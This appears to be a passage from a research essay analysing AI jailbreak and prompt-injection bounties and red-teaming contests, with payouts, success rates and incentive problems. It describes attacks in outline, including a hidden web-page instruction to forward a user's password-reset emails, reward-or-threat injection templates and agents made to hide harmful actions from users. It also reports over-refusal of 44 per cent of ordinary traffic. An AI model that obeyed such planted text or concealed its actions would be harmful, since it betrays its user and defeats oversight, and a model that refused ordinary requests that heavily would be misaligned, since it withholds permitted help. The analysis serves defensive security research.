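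Suppose someone needs detailed answers for all ten steps of a process. If a jailbreak gets each answer 60 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6 per cent (0.6 to the power of 10). If it gets each answer 95 per cent of the time, the chance is about 60 per cent. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, taking the rate of 60 per cent per answer from their most successful hunter. They estimated that their safeguards could reduce the help a misuser gets with a process of many steps by several orders of magnitude. They offer this only as an illustration, because real steps are not independent or equally difficult.

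The measure does not account for attackers who already have most of the knowledge they need. A trained chemist who knows nine of the ten steps needs only one answer, and has a 60 per cent chance of getting it from the weaker jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak that reliably gave that answer would be as useful to the chemist as a universal one, but a hunter who reported it would earn at most a small partial award.

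Paying for universal jailbreaks also tends to reward depth, because the technique has to work on the hardest question as well as the easiest. In Anthropic's first programme, more than 30 reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest of ten questions, but only four contained one to the hardest.

### A narrow jailbreak with large consequences

In June 2026 a narrow jailbreak led the US government to place export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released for general use three days earlier, to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government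 allowed some US organisations to use the second model, Claude Mythos 5, again. It had lifted the controls on both models by 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government had evidently taken the report more seriously. Anthropic also said that no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was yet known.

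The company then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Universality is therefore only one of the four scores. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but Anthropic can still raise the overall rating if one output is dangerous enough, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

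The published rules of Anthropic's biology bounty contain no such exception. Researchers can now report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, although Anthropic's announcements don't mention a reward.

### Anthropic's first programme

Anthropic ran its first jailbreak bounty through HackerOne in 2024 to test Constitutional Classifiers, AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. Of 800 applicants, Anthropic invited 405, choosing them for their experience, availability and ethical judgement. They included academics, professional testers of language models and newcomers. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

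These hunters tried to get answers to ten questions, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer passed if an automatic grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the hunters spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that range.

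None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report covered more than five questions, and the best hunter's reports together covered six.

Whether this counts as finding no universal jailbreaks depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, requires only a majority. Under that definition, the nine reports with answers to more than six questions seem to qualify, at least at the lower standard of detail. Anthropic's announcements use the strictest definition, which requires an answer to every question.

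Hunters responded to the payment rules much as critics of bounties would expect. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguards, and they think many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Hunters could also earn the reward with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful jailbreak.

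One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. Sharma and colleagues don't count it against the classifiers. But the flaw would have been just as useful to a misuser, so the programme found a severe flaw, though not the kind Anthropic was looking for.

The pay was modest for the amount of searching. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour. By comparison, Finifter and colleagues' old figure of $150,000 a year for a browser security developer is about $72 an hour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that hunters might find stronger attacks if the incentives were good enough.

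The system also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. No real product could be that strict, so the result provides little evidence about a version that people would be willing to use.

### The public challenge of February 2025

In the next test, from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answered and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

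Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. All 339 passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who tried it and failed.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one team's jailbreak to be universal and another's to be borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two teams used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $30,000 but paid $55,000, so that all four teams received something.

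An open crowd found in a week what 183 invited hunters had missed in two months, but defenders of bounties couldn't fairly cite this comparison because the two groups faced different tests. The crowd probably faced Anthropic's improved classifiers, which increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The crowd also had eight questions on one subject, while the invited hunters had ten on a wider range of subjects.

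Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic notes that a real attacker could find this out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they emerged. A universal jailbreak would therefore have been harder to find and keep using outside the challenge.

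It's unclear whether the prizes made a difference. All four successes came after Anthropic announced the prizes, but by then people had also had more time to learn how the system behaved.

### The $25,000 programme and the classifier results of 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic went back to inviting hunters, and offered them up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Some had taken part in the first programme and others were new. Anthropic kept the group small so that it could give quick feedback. The programme ended on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

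Cunningham and colleagues give results for four versions of the classifiers. In each case the testers were paid bounty hunters, and HackerOne helped to run the work. The paper doesn't name the individual programmes, but the Claude 3.7 Sonnet results probably come from the $25,000 one. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

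| Classifier version | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Across the four versions, bounty hunters found 21 high-risk vulnerabilities, five of which got the model to answer every question. These bounties bring in severe jailbreaks, though Anthropic has tended to emphasise in its announcements how few there were.

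Hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is one for every 198,000 attempts, compared with about one for every 53,000 against the last-generation classifiers. A second find would have doubled the rate for the production version, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Some of the improvement may also come from changes to the rules. Before testing the two-stage version, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, increased payments for universal jailbreaks and cut them for less universal ones. It added a bonus of 5 per cent for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail in an unguarded model's answer, which gave hunters a reason to go beyond the pass mark. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave hunters sample questions with the grading criteria.

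No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak in the two latest versions, which is more impressive given the better pay for finding one. The lower pay for partial jailbreaks makes the count of high-risk vulnerabilities less impressive, because a hunter whose technique answered six of the eight questions might have decided it was no longer worth reporting, or might have kept trying for all eight and run out of time.

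### What the attempts and hours add

Anthropic asks hunters how long they took to develop a jailbreak, and this time is a more direct sign of a flaw's depth than rediscovery. The four complete jailbreaks of the last-generation classifiers took an average of 27 hours each, and the one for the exchange version took 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours. These times are the hunters' own estimates and exclude hunters who found nothing.

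Anthropic can partly make up for that omission because the bounty hunters work on its own systems, which keep a record of every failed attempt. It used about 7,000 exchanges from such tests to compare new classifiers.

Some people appear to have joined the programme to use Claude for other purposes, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of queries. Anthropic also replaced hunters' general credits with free access to a designated test version of the model.

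### Universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed

The two-stage classifiers allow a rare comparison between a bounty and another kind of search. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts against them without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

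This supports the critics' claim that bounties can leave severe, deep flaws in place. Most of the software cases are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much bounty hunters had searched or whether the flaw existed when they searched. Here the hunters had searched heavily, for a reward of up to $35,000, and someone else succeeded on the same version.

The comparison doesn't show why the hunters failed. The experts may have been more skilled, spent longer or had better tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't name the experts or say how many hours they spent, but they thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system. If the experts did better mainly because of automated tools, hunters may catch up as such tools spread.

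Anthropic said in its summary of the paper that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version. Anthropic did not report how hard experts outside the bounty had tried to find one, which is worth asking given the experience with the two-stage version.

### The standing programme

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is now always open, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of the classifiers that guard its most advanced public model. The program covers only questions about biological threats, so its results provide no direct evidence about chemical or nuclear ones.

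A permanent programme suits long searches better than a one-week challenge, since hunters can submit a report whenever it is ready. But the payment is less predictable, because Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and has discretion over whether a jailbreak reveals enough to qualify. Hunters do get free access to the model, though, so they lose mainly time if a search fails.

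### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began with a bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to answer them with several. It has since repeated the offer for newer models:

| Testing began | Model | Questions | Reward for one universal prompt | Set reward for using several prompts |
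|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop application only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not published | $50,000 | None |

Changes to the rules have affected what counts as severe. From the second bounty onwards, the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation system, according to the company's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). This makes the test more realistic, because a misuser who triggers moderation may lose the account before getting the remaining answers.

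OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and dropped the fixed reward for jailbreaks that use several prompts. If the questions are equally hard, having fewer makes it easier to get answers to all of them. In the earlier illustration, a jailbreak that works 60 per cent of the time would get answers to all five questions about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for all ten. Dropping the fixed reward gives hunters less reason to look for jailbreaks that need several prompts, although a patient misuser could do as much harm with five separate prompts as with one. OpenAI may still pay for partial success, but hunters can't know in advance how much.

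The scope was narrow too. Hunters could test GPT-5.5 only in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the bounty did not cover jailbreaks that worked only in ChatGPT. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

On 9 July, before that period ended, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. From 28 July only GPT-5.6 was in scope. OpenAI did not say whether anyone had won the earlier rewards, and the increase is not evidence either way. A company might double a reward because nobody had claimed it, because good hunters were going elsewhere, or because it thought a jailbreak of the new model would do more harm.

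The first three bounties also promised the main reward only to the first person to succeed. Anyone who later found a different universal jailbreak could get at most a smaller, discretionary award. Anthropic's offer to pay for each new one gives hunters more reason to keep looking after the first success, so they should find more of the jailbreaks that exist.

### Results from OpenAI's other tests

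OpenAI has published more about its other searches. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, states that the company used over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years. The company also says that it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, adds protections and tests again.

Outside experts at the UK AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, though for cybersecurity tasks rather than biology. They found them in every round of testing before the launch, in some cases within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites the same system card. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

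These finds show that a universal jailbreak isn't necessarily hard for a skilled team to find. They don't show that the biology reward would be easy to win, because the two subjects can have different safeguards and OpenAI may have given the institute better access than bounty hunters get. The institute's staff, like the experts who beat Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, were not hunting for a bounty.

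### Vetting and non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both select who can take part in their current biology bounties. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and in 2025 also asked for a 150-word plan. Anthropic looks for experienced testers or people who have already found jailbreaks. This caution is justified because a successful participant ends up with both a working jailbreak and the dangerous answers. Vetting should also reduce the careless reports that have overwhelmed some software programmes.

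Requiring a track record makes the group of hunters less varied. Ezequiel Pereira, the high-school student who got into Google's internal applications, might have struggled to show one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that even their 405 invited hunters represented only some of the people who might attack a model. Anyone could enter the public challenge, but it would have been a better test of what unknown people can do if Anthropic had used the same system and questions as in the invitation-only programme.

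Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to reveal the questions, the models tested, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even a fixed one. OpenAI's agreements for the first three bounties covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Barring participants from discussing their work probably puts off some capable people. Academics need to publish, and security firms such as XBOW and Hacktron gain publicity by describing what they broke. For them, a $35,000 reward under that restriction may be worth less than a smaller one with permission to publish. A hunter who thinks the company has rated a jailbreak too low also can't publish the evidence, whereas brutecat could once Google had fixed the flaws he found.

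Secrecy does have a safety benefit. A published jailbreak can spread to people who could not have found it themselves, and Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a lower score to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The argument for secrecy is weaker once the company has fixed the vulnerability, although someone might adapt the old technique to get past the new safeguards.

Under the agreements, the public depends on what each company decides to release. Anthropic has published the number of attempts and successes for several of its tests, as well as the footnote about the experts, which was unfavourable to its bounty. OpenAI's announcements give no results for any of its four biology bounties, and a winner couldn't describe the finding without permission.

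Claims from outside the bounties are hard to judge for a different reason. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed a public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026, saying that the outputs offered no meaningful help to people trying to misuse the model. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher complained in December that bypasses described in July still worked and that the company had not replied.

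OpenAI could publish how many people it admitted, how long they searched and how many questions their best prompts answered, without describing any technique. These figures would be of almost no help to someone seeking to misuse the model. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has won the $50,000 reward or, if no one has, whether skilled people tried hard and failed or few people tried.

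## Bounties and contests for prompt injection and other model flaws

Bounties for universal jailbreaks can use a fixed list of forbidden questions, but no company can list every harm an attacker might attempt through prompt injection, because the possible harms depend on what the model can do for its user. Bounties for prompt injection therefore need different rules, and some organisations run contests instead.

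### Why model flaws fit ordinary bounty rules badly

Engineers find it harder to reproduce a language model's flaws during triage because the model can respond differently to the same input. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful injections on the same models and found that many failed the second time. If an injection works on one attempt in five, an engineer who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who puts the same text in 1,000 emails can still expect about 200 successes.

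Model flaws are also harder to repair. An engineer can fix an SQL injection by changing the code that passes a user's input to the database. A model that follows instructions on a web page has no such line of code to change. Developers can retrain the model, filter what it reads or restrict what it can do, but an attacker may still find a wording that works.

This makes it hard to decide what counts as a duplicate. Google's main programme typically pays once per root cause. All prompt injections arguably have the same root cause, which is that models don't reliably separate their user's instructions from the other text they read. A programme that took this view would pay for only one injection, while a programme that treated every wording as a new flaw might pay for the same attack thousands of times.

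Finally, the severity of an injection depends on what the model can reach. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling any model that reads it to find the user's password-reset emails and send them to an outside address. A user asks a model to summarise the page, and the model obeys the hidden text as far as it can:

| What the model can do | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Only write answers in a chat window | The user gets an odd answer | Little or none |
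| Read the user's email, but contact nobody else | Private messages appear in the summary, which only the user sees | Low |
| Read and send email, with the user approving each message | The attacker gets the messages if the user approves without looking | Medium or high |
| Read and send email freely | The attacker gets the messages and can try to take over the user's other accounts | High or critical |

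The model and the hidden text are the same in every row. A company can therefore make a harmless flaw severe by giving its chatbot access to email, without changing the model. A hunter who reported the injection before the chatbot had that access would probably have earned nothing. Justin Gardner, a bounty hunter quoted in HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, thinks many of the real vulnerabilities come from companies building AI into the working parts of their products.

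### What OpenAI and Google pay for

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, pays for prompt injections that hijack someone else's agent and make it leak sensitive data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). An agent here is a product that acts for its user, such as an AI browser. The injection must work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI's private biology bounties cover some of them.

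Google's AI programme, launched in October 2025, draws a similar line. It excludes jailbreaks and "content-related" prompt injections, according to a summary of SecurityWeek's report, but other injections can qualify. Google's examples include one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

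| | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Google's AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Injection that makes a product take a harmful action | Pays if it works at least half the time | Pays up to $20,000 before bonuses |
| Injection that leaks a user's sensitive data | Pays on the same condition | Pays up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| Injection that changes only what the model writes | Excluded unless it could lead to real harm | Excluded |
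| Jailbreak | Excluded | Excluded |
| Highest reward | $7,500 | $30,000 with bonuses |

Google's reward amounts come from Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* and apply to its flagship products. OpenAI's maximum reward comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI may move a report to its security bounty, where a prompt injection could earn much more.

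OpenAI and Google seem to exclude some flaws because models are hard to repair. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI wants reports to show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It won't pay for jailbreak results such as rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. Google's AI bounty grew out of an older programme, whose *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a product's features. An odd answer from a chatbot is more like an abuse risk, because engineers can't simply remove the model's ability to follow instructions.

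These rules direct hunters to the connections between a model and its tools, where a flaw can do the most damage and engineers have the best chance of limiting that damage. They give hunters less reason to study the underlying weakness in the model. Someone who finds a new way to make models follow instructions in hidden text will earn nothing for demonstrating it in a chatbot without tools, even if it would also work in future agents.

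OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold makes triage easier, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An injection that works one time in ten can still harm many people if an attacker sends it widely. The threshold is also hard to apply fairly. If engineers run each injection ten times and require five successes, an injection that works 60 per cent of the time would fail the test about 17 per cent of the time, and one that works 40 per cent of the time would pass about 37 per cent of the time. More runs would reduce both errors.

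### HackerOne's growth figures

According to HackerOne (2025), valid reports of AI flaws rose by 210 per cent in a year, and those of prompt injection by 540 per cent. The announcement gave no counts. A company deciding how much to spend on prompt injection would want them, because a rise of 540 per cent could be from 10 reports to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400.

HackerOne reported that the number of programmes with AI in scope grew by 270 per cent to 1,121, which implies about 300 a year earlier. The number of programmes multiplied by 3.7 while valid AI reports multiplied by 3.1, so the average programme received about 16 per cent fewer AI reports than a year earlier. Prompt injection reports still rose by about 73 per cent per programme. Programmes that added AI late in the year had less time to receive reports, which may explain some of the fall, but much of the growth in total reports probably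 came from companies inviting hunters to test more AI products.

If HackerOne counts every prompt injection as an AI flaw, the percentages mean that prompt injection's share of AI reports roughly doubled. That share was at most about 48 per cent the year before, since it can't exceed 100 per cent now. The announcement doesn't break the injections down by severity, so most could have caused only odd chatbot answers, or most could have let attackers steal data.

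### Two large contests

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, runs public contests in which people attack models in simulated settings. It held the first of two large contests with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could attack directly in conversation or plant instructions in material the agent would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model failed in every scenario at least once. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent.

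Dziemian and colleagues describe a later three-week contest, held at the end of 2025 and limited to planted instructions. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
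| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

Models may have improved between the two contests even though the success rates were similar, because the rules also changed. The later contest used newer models, but it excluded direct attacks, which had been less successful, and added a requirement that attacks hide the harm from the user.

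Neither rate predicts how often attacks succeed in real life. In the later contest, participants could see the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off the filters that some of them normally place around their models. But participants had only one turn to make each attack work, while a real attacker might be able to build one up over several.

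Each successful contest entry cost the sponsors a few dollars, while a good bug bounty report costs thousands. But a bounty report usually describes a flaw in a working product, and many of the successful contest entries may have exploited the same weakness.

### Many variants or new kinds of attack

The 2025 contest mostly rewarded the number of successes. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, $86,000 went to the people who broke the most scenarios, and participants shared another $45,000 in proportion to their successes. Each person could count only one success per scenario on each model, but could earn money again by using the same attack on a different model or in a different scenario.

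Gray Swan gave an example in which each success was worth $5. At that rate, a participant whose template worked in ten scenarios on 20 models would earn $1,000, while someone who found a new kind of attack that worked in one scenario on one model would earn $5. That person would also have to wait for the money, because Gray Swan carried totals under $100 over to later contests. Gray Swan required each person's entries to be "meaningfully distinct" only for the $10,000 it set aside for a different problem, models refusing harmless requests. It did offer $300 to the first person to break a model in all of a week's new scenarios, which gave people some reason to persist with difficult models.

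The results included many variants of the same attacks. Zou and colleagues found that most successful attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and model, but a significant number worked on others with minimal changes. One template succeeded in 58 per cent of the scenarios on one of Google's older models and in 33 per cent on two models from other companies.

Dziemian and colleagues found a similar pattern. They looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Several models began to fail more often around the time participants discovered templates like these.

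The five groups contained only 117 attacks in total, but the other successes may include near-duplicates too. A template reworded many times for just one or two scenarios would not appear in any group. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates from the data, so an attack that differed from another by a single character counted as new.

They also sorted the attacks by technique. A language model labelled the tactics in each submission, and the researchers grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, then merged these into 27 strategies, a number that depends on how finely they chose to divide the attacks. Well before the contest, other researchers had described two of the three most successful strategies, such as offering the model rewards or threatening it with punishment.

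Payment per success seems to have brought in a few broadly useful templates and many variations on known tricks. The templates are valuable because each reveals a weakness that many models share. Once a developer knows about a template, further rewordings of it add little. The contest also supports the argument that crowds need variety, because each of the four most widely used templates came from a different person. Although the 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, a sponsor would have struggled to know in advance which four to hire.

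The most useful attacks were the hardest to find. Attacks succeeded about once in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and about once in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a sample of successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A contest that pays the same for every success therefore gives people little reason to work on the models whose failures would be most informative to developers. Gray Swan hid the models' names, but participants could still move to whichever ones were easiest to break.

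Experiments with automated attackers suggest that variety matters for defence too. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which two attack programs targeted the same small model. One produced 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each set, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger set failed on 19 tasks, while the other failed on 11. The larger set also gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons.

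The researchers think the attack programs kept reusing techniques that had already worked. Their own system gives an attacker an extra reward for a successful technique it hasn't used before. Models trained with this system resisted attacks well, but it also teaches them to check whether each action serves the user's request, so their resistance can't be credited to varied attacks alone. Human attackers may also respond to rewards differently from these programs.

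Organisers have tried other ways of rewarding originality. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This discourages people from padding an old attack, although a short attack isn't necessarily new or severe. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest offered four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed a panel of judges. Judging rewards new ideas more directly, but a panel would struggle to read 62,000 successful attacks.

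Original attacks will matter more as companies automate the production of variants of known ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, so OpenAI can now produce large numbers of variants without paying outsiders. A contest adds most if entrants find techniques that such a model has missed.

### The contest of October 2026

Gray Swan opened its largest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, on 20 October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants attacked production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. The report calls the contest a bug bounty. It is closer to one than the earlier contests were, because a successful attack is more likely to work on a product people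 use.

Such attacks also demand more technical skill. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models have since become substantially more robust and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. He still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new platform includes training for beginners.

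A smaller, more expert group might find deeper flaws, but it might also exclude people like the lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's admission that the pool of capable people has shrunk is fairly believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest. Gray Swan benefits from a large crowd, since it advertises the variety of its participants to AI companies.

### Paying for departures from documentation

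At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI ran a broader bounty on OLMo, its openly published language model. It offered to pay for reports of any significant way the model failed to behave as its documentation claimed. The organisers had deliberately made the claims too ambitious so that participants would have plenty to disprove. Over two days, 495 people took part and sent 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000 (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

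This rule avoids some of the problems with model flaws. Nobody has to identify a faulty line of code, and the flaw doesn't have to involve an attacker. For example, a model can do harm by inventing court cases for an honest lawyer, but that would not be a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

The rule also requires a different kind of evidence, because one bad answer doesn't disprove a claim about how a model usually behaves. Suppose the documentation claims that a filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests. If a hunter chooses 30 requests fairly and six get through, the claim is probably wrong, because if it were true, six or more would get through only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, which made it hard for anyone to report only the failures.

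Most participants weren't used to building this sort of case, and many sent single jailbreaks. On the first day, the organisers introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 award for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 award, so the organisers stopped paying it for jailbreaks by the end of the day.

One security engineer, who had relied heavily on jailbreaks, was frustrated by the change but later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that small rewards can keep newcomers involved and that a programme can then move them towards deeper work by changing what it pays for.

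The broader rule may have widened coverage less than the organisers hoped. OLMo's documentation claimed that the model suited all common uses, so hackers could have tested almost anything, but the vast majority of reports concerned its content filter. Hackers at DEF CON are used to getting past defences, and they kept doing so here. The reports did reveal jailbreaks that the institute had not accounted for, and they led the organisers to discover that they had set up the filter to be more permissive than they intended.

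The clearest gain in coverage came from a participant with a background in policy research. He noticed that the documentation implied OLMo could give legal advice, then showed that it readily did so and sometimes made things up. OpenAI's and Google's current AI bounties probably wouldn't pay for this finding, because it doesn't involve an attacker hijacking anything. Finding the flaw didn't take much technical skill, but someone had to think of asking, which fits the defenders' argument that different people notice different things.

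However, such a bounty takes a lot of work to run. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and they sometimes needed legal or other specialist advice. Most reports failed the first check, usually because they gave one example of a weakness the institute already knew about.

A company can also easily respond to a reported flaw by changing the model's documentation instead of the model. After the finding about legal advice, the organisers changed the documentation to say that OLMo was not suitable for that use. This warns careful users, but the model will still answer legal questions. If a company paid only for departures from its documentation, it could reduce its bill and the number of reports by promising less, without making the model safer.

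## What an unclaimed bounty says about the flaws that remain

A bounty may bring in no reports because the product is hard to break or because few capable people tried. Companies would prefer the first explanation, and they can cite an economic argument for it that is older than most bounty programmes.

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, which he defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already judged codes similarly, by estimating what an attacker would spend using the cheapest tools and the best known methods. Schechter thought software makers neglected security partly because buyers couldn't tell a secure product from an insecure one, and a price would let buyers compare them.

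### How a reward could measure security

In Schechter's scheme, a company offers a fixed reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Breaking the system must then cost at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have a reason to claim it. His example was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys of its encryption system.

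A claimed reward, by contrast, sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking a product. If a company pays $5,000 for a flaw in a competitor's product, Schechter reasoned, a criminal could have bought the flaw for the same price, so breaking that product costs no more than $5,000. But many hunters wouldn't sell to a criminal, so a criminal might have to pay more.

A high fixed reward is expensive, since the company pays it for easy flaws too. Schechter therefore suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. Suppose finding a flaw would cost the best hunter $5,000 and the next best $12,000. The best hunter can hold out for more than $5,000, but if he waits until the reward passes $12,000, his rival may claim it first. The company therefore pays between $5,000 and $12,000, although an attacker as good as the best hunter could find the flaw for only $5,000. In *Bug Auctions*,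 Ozment argued that such a scheme is best understood as an auction, and used auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to attack.

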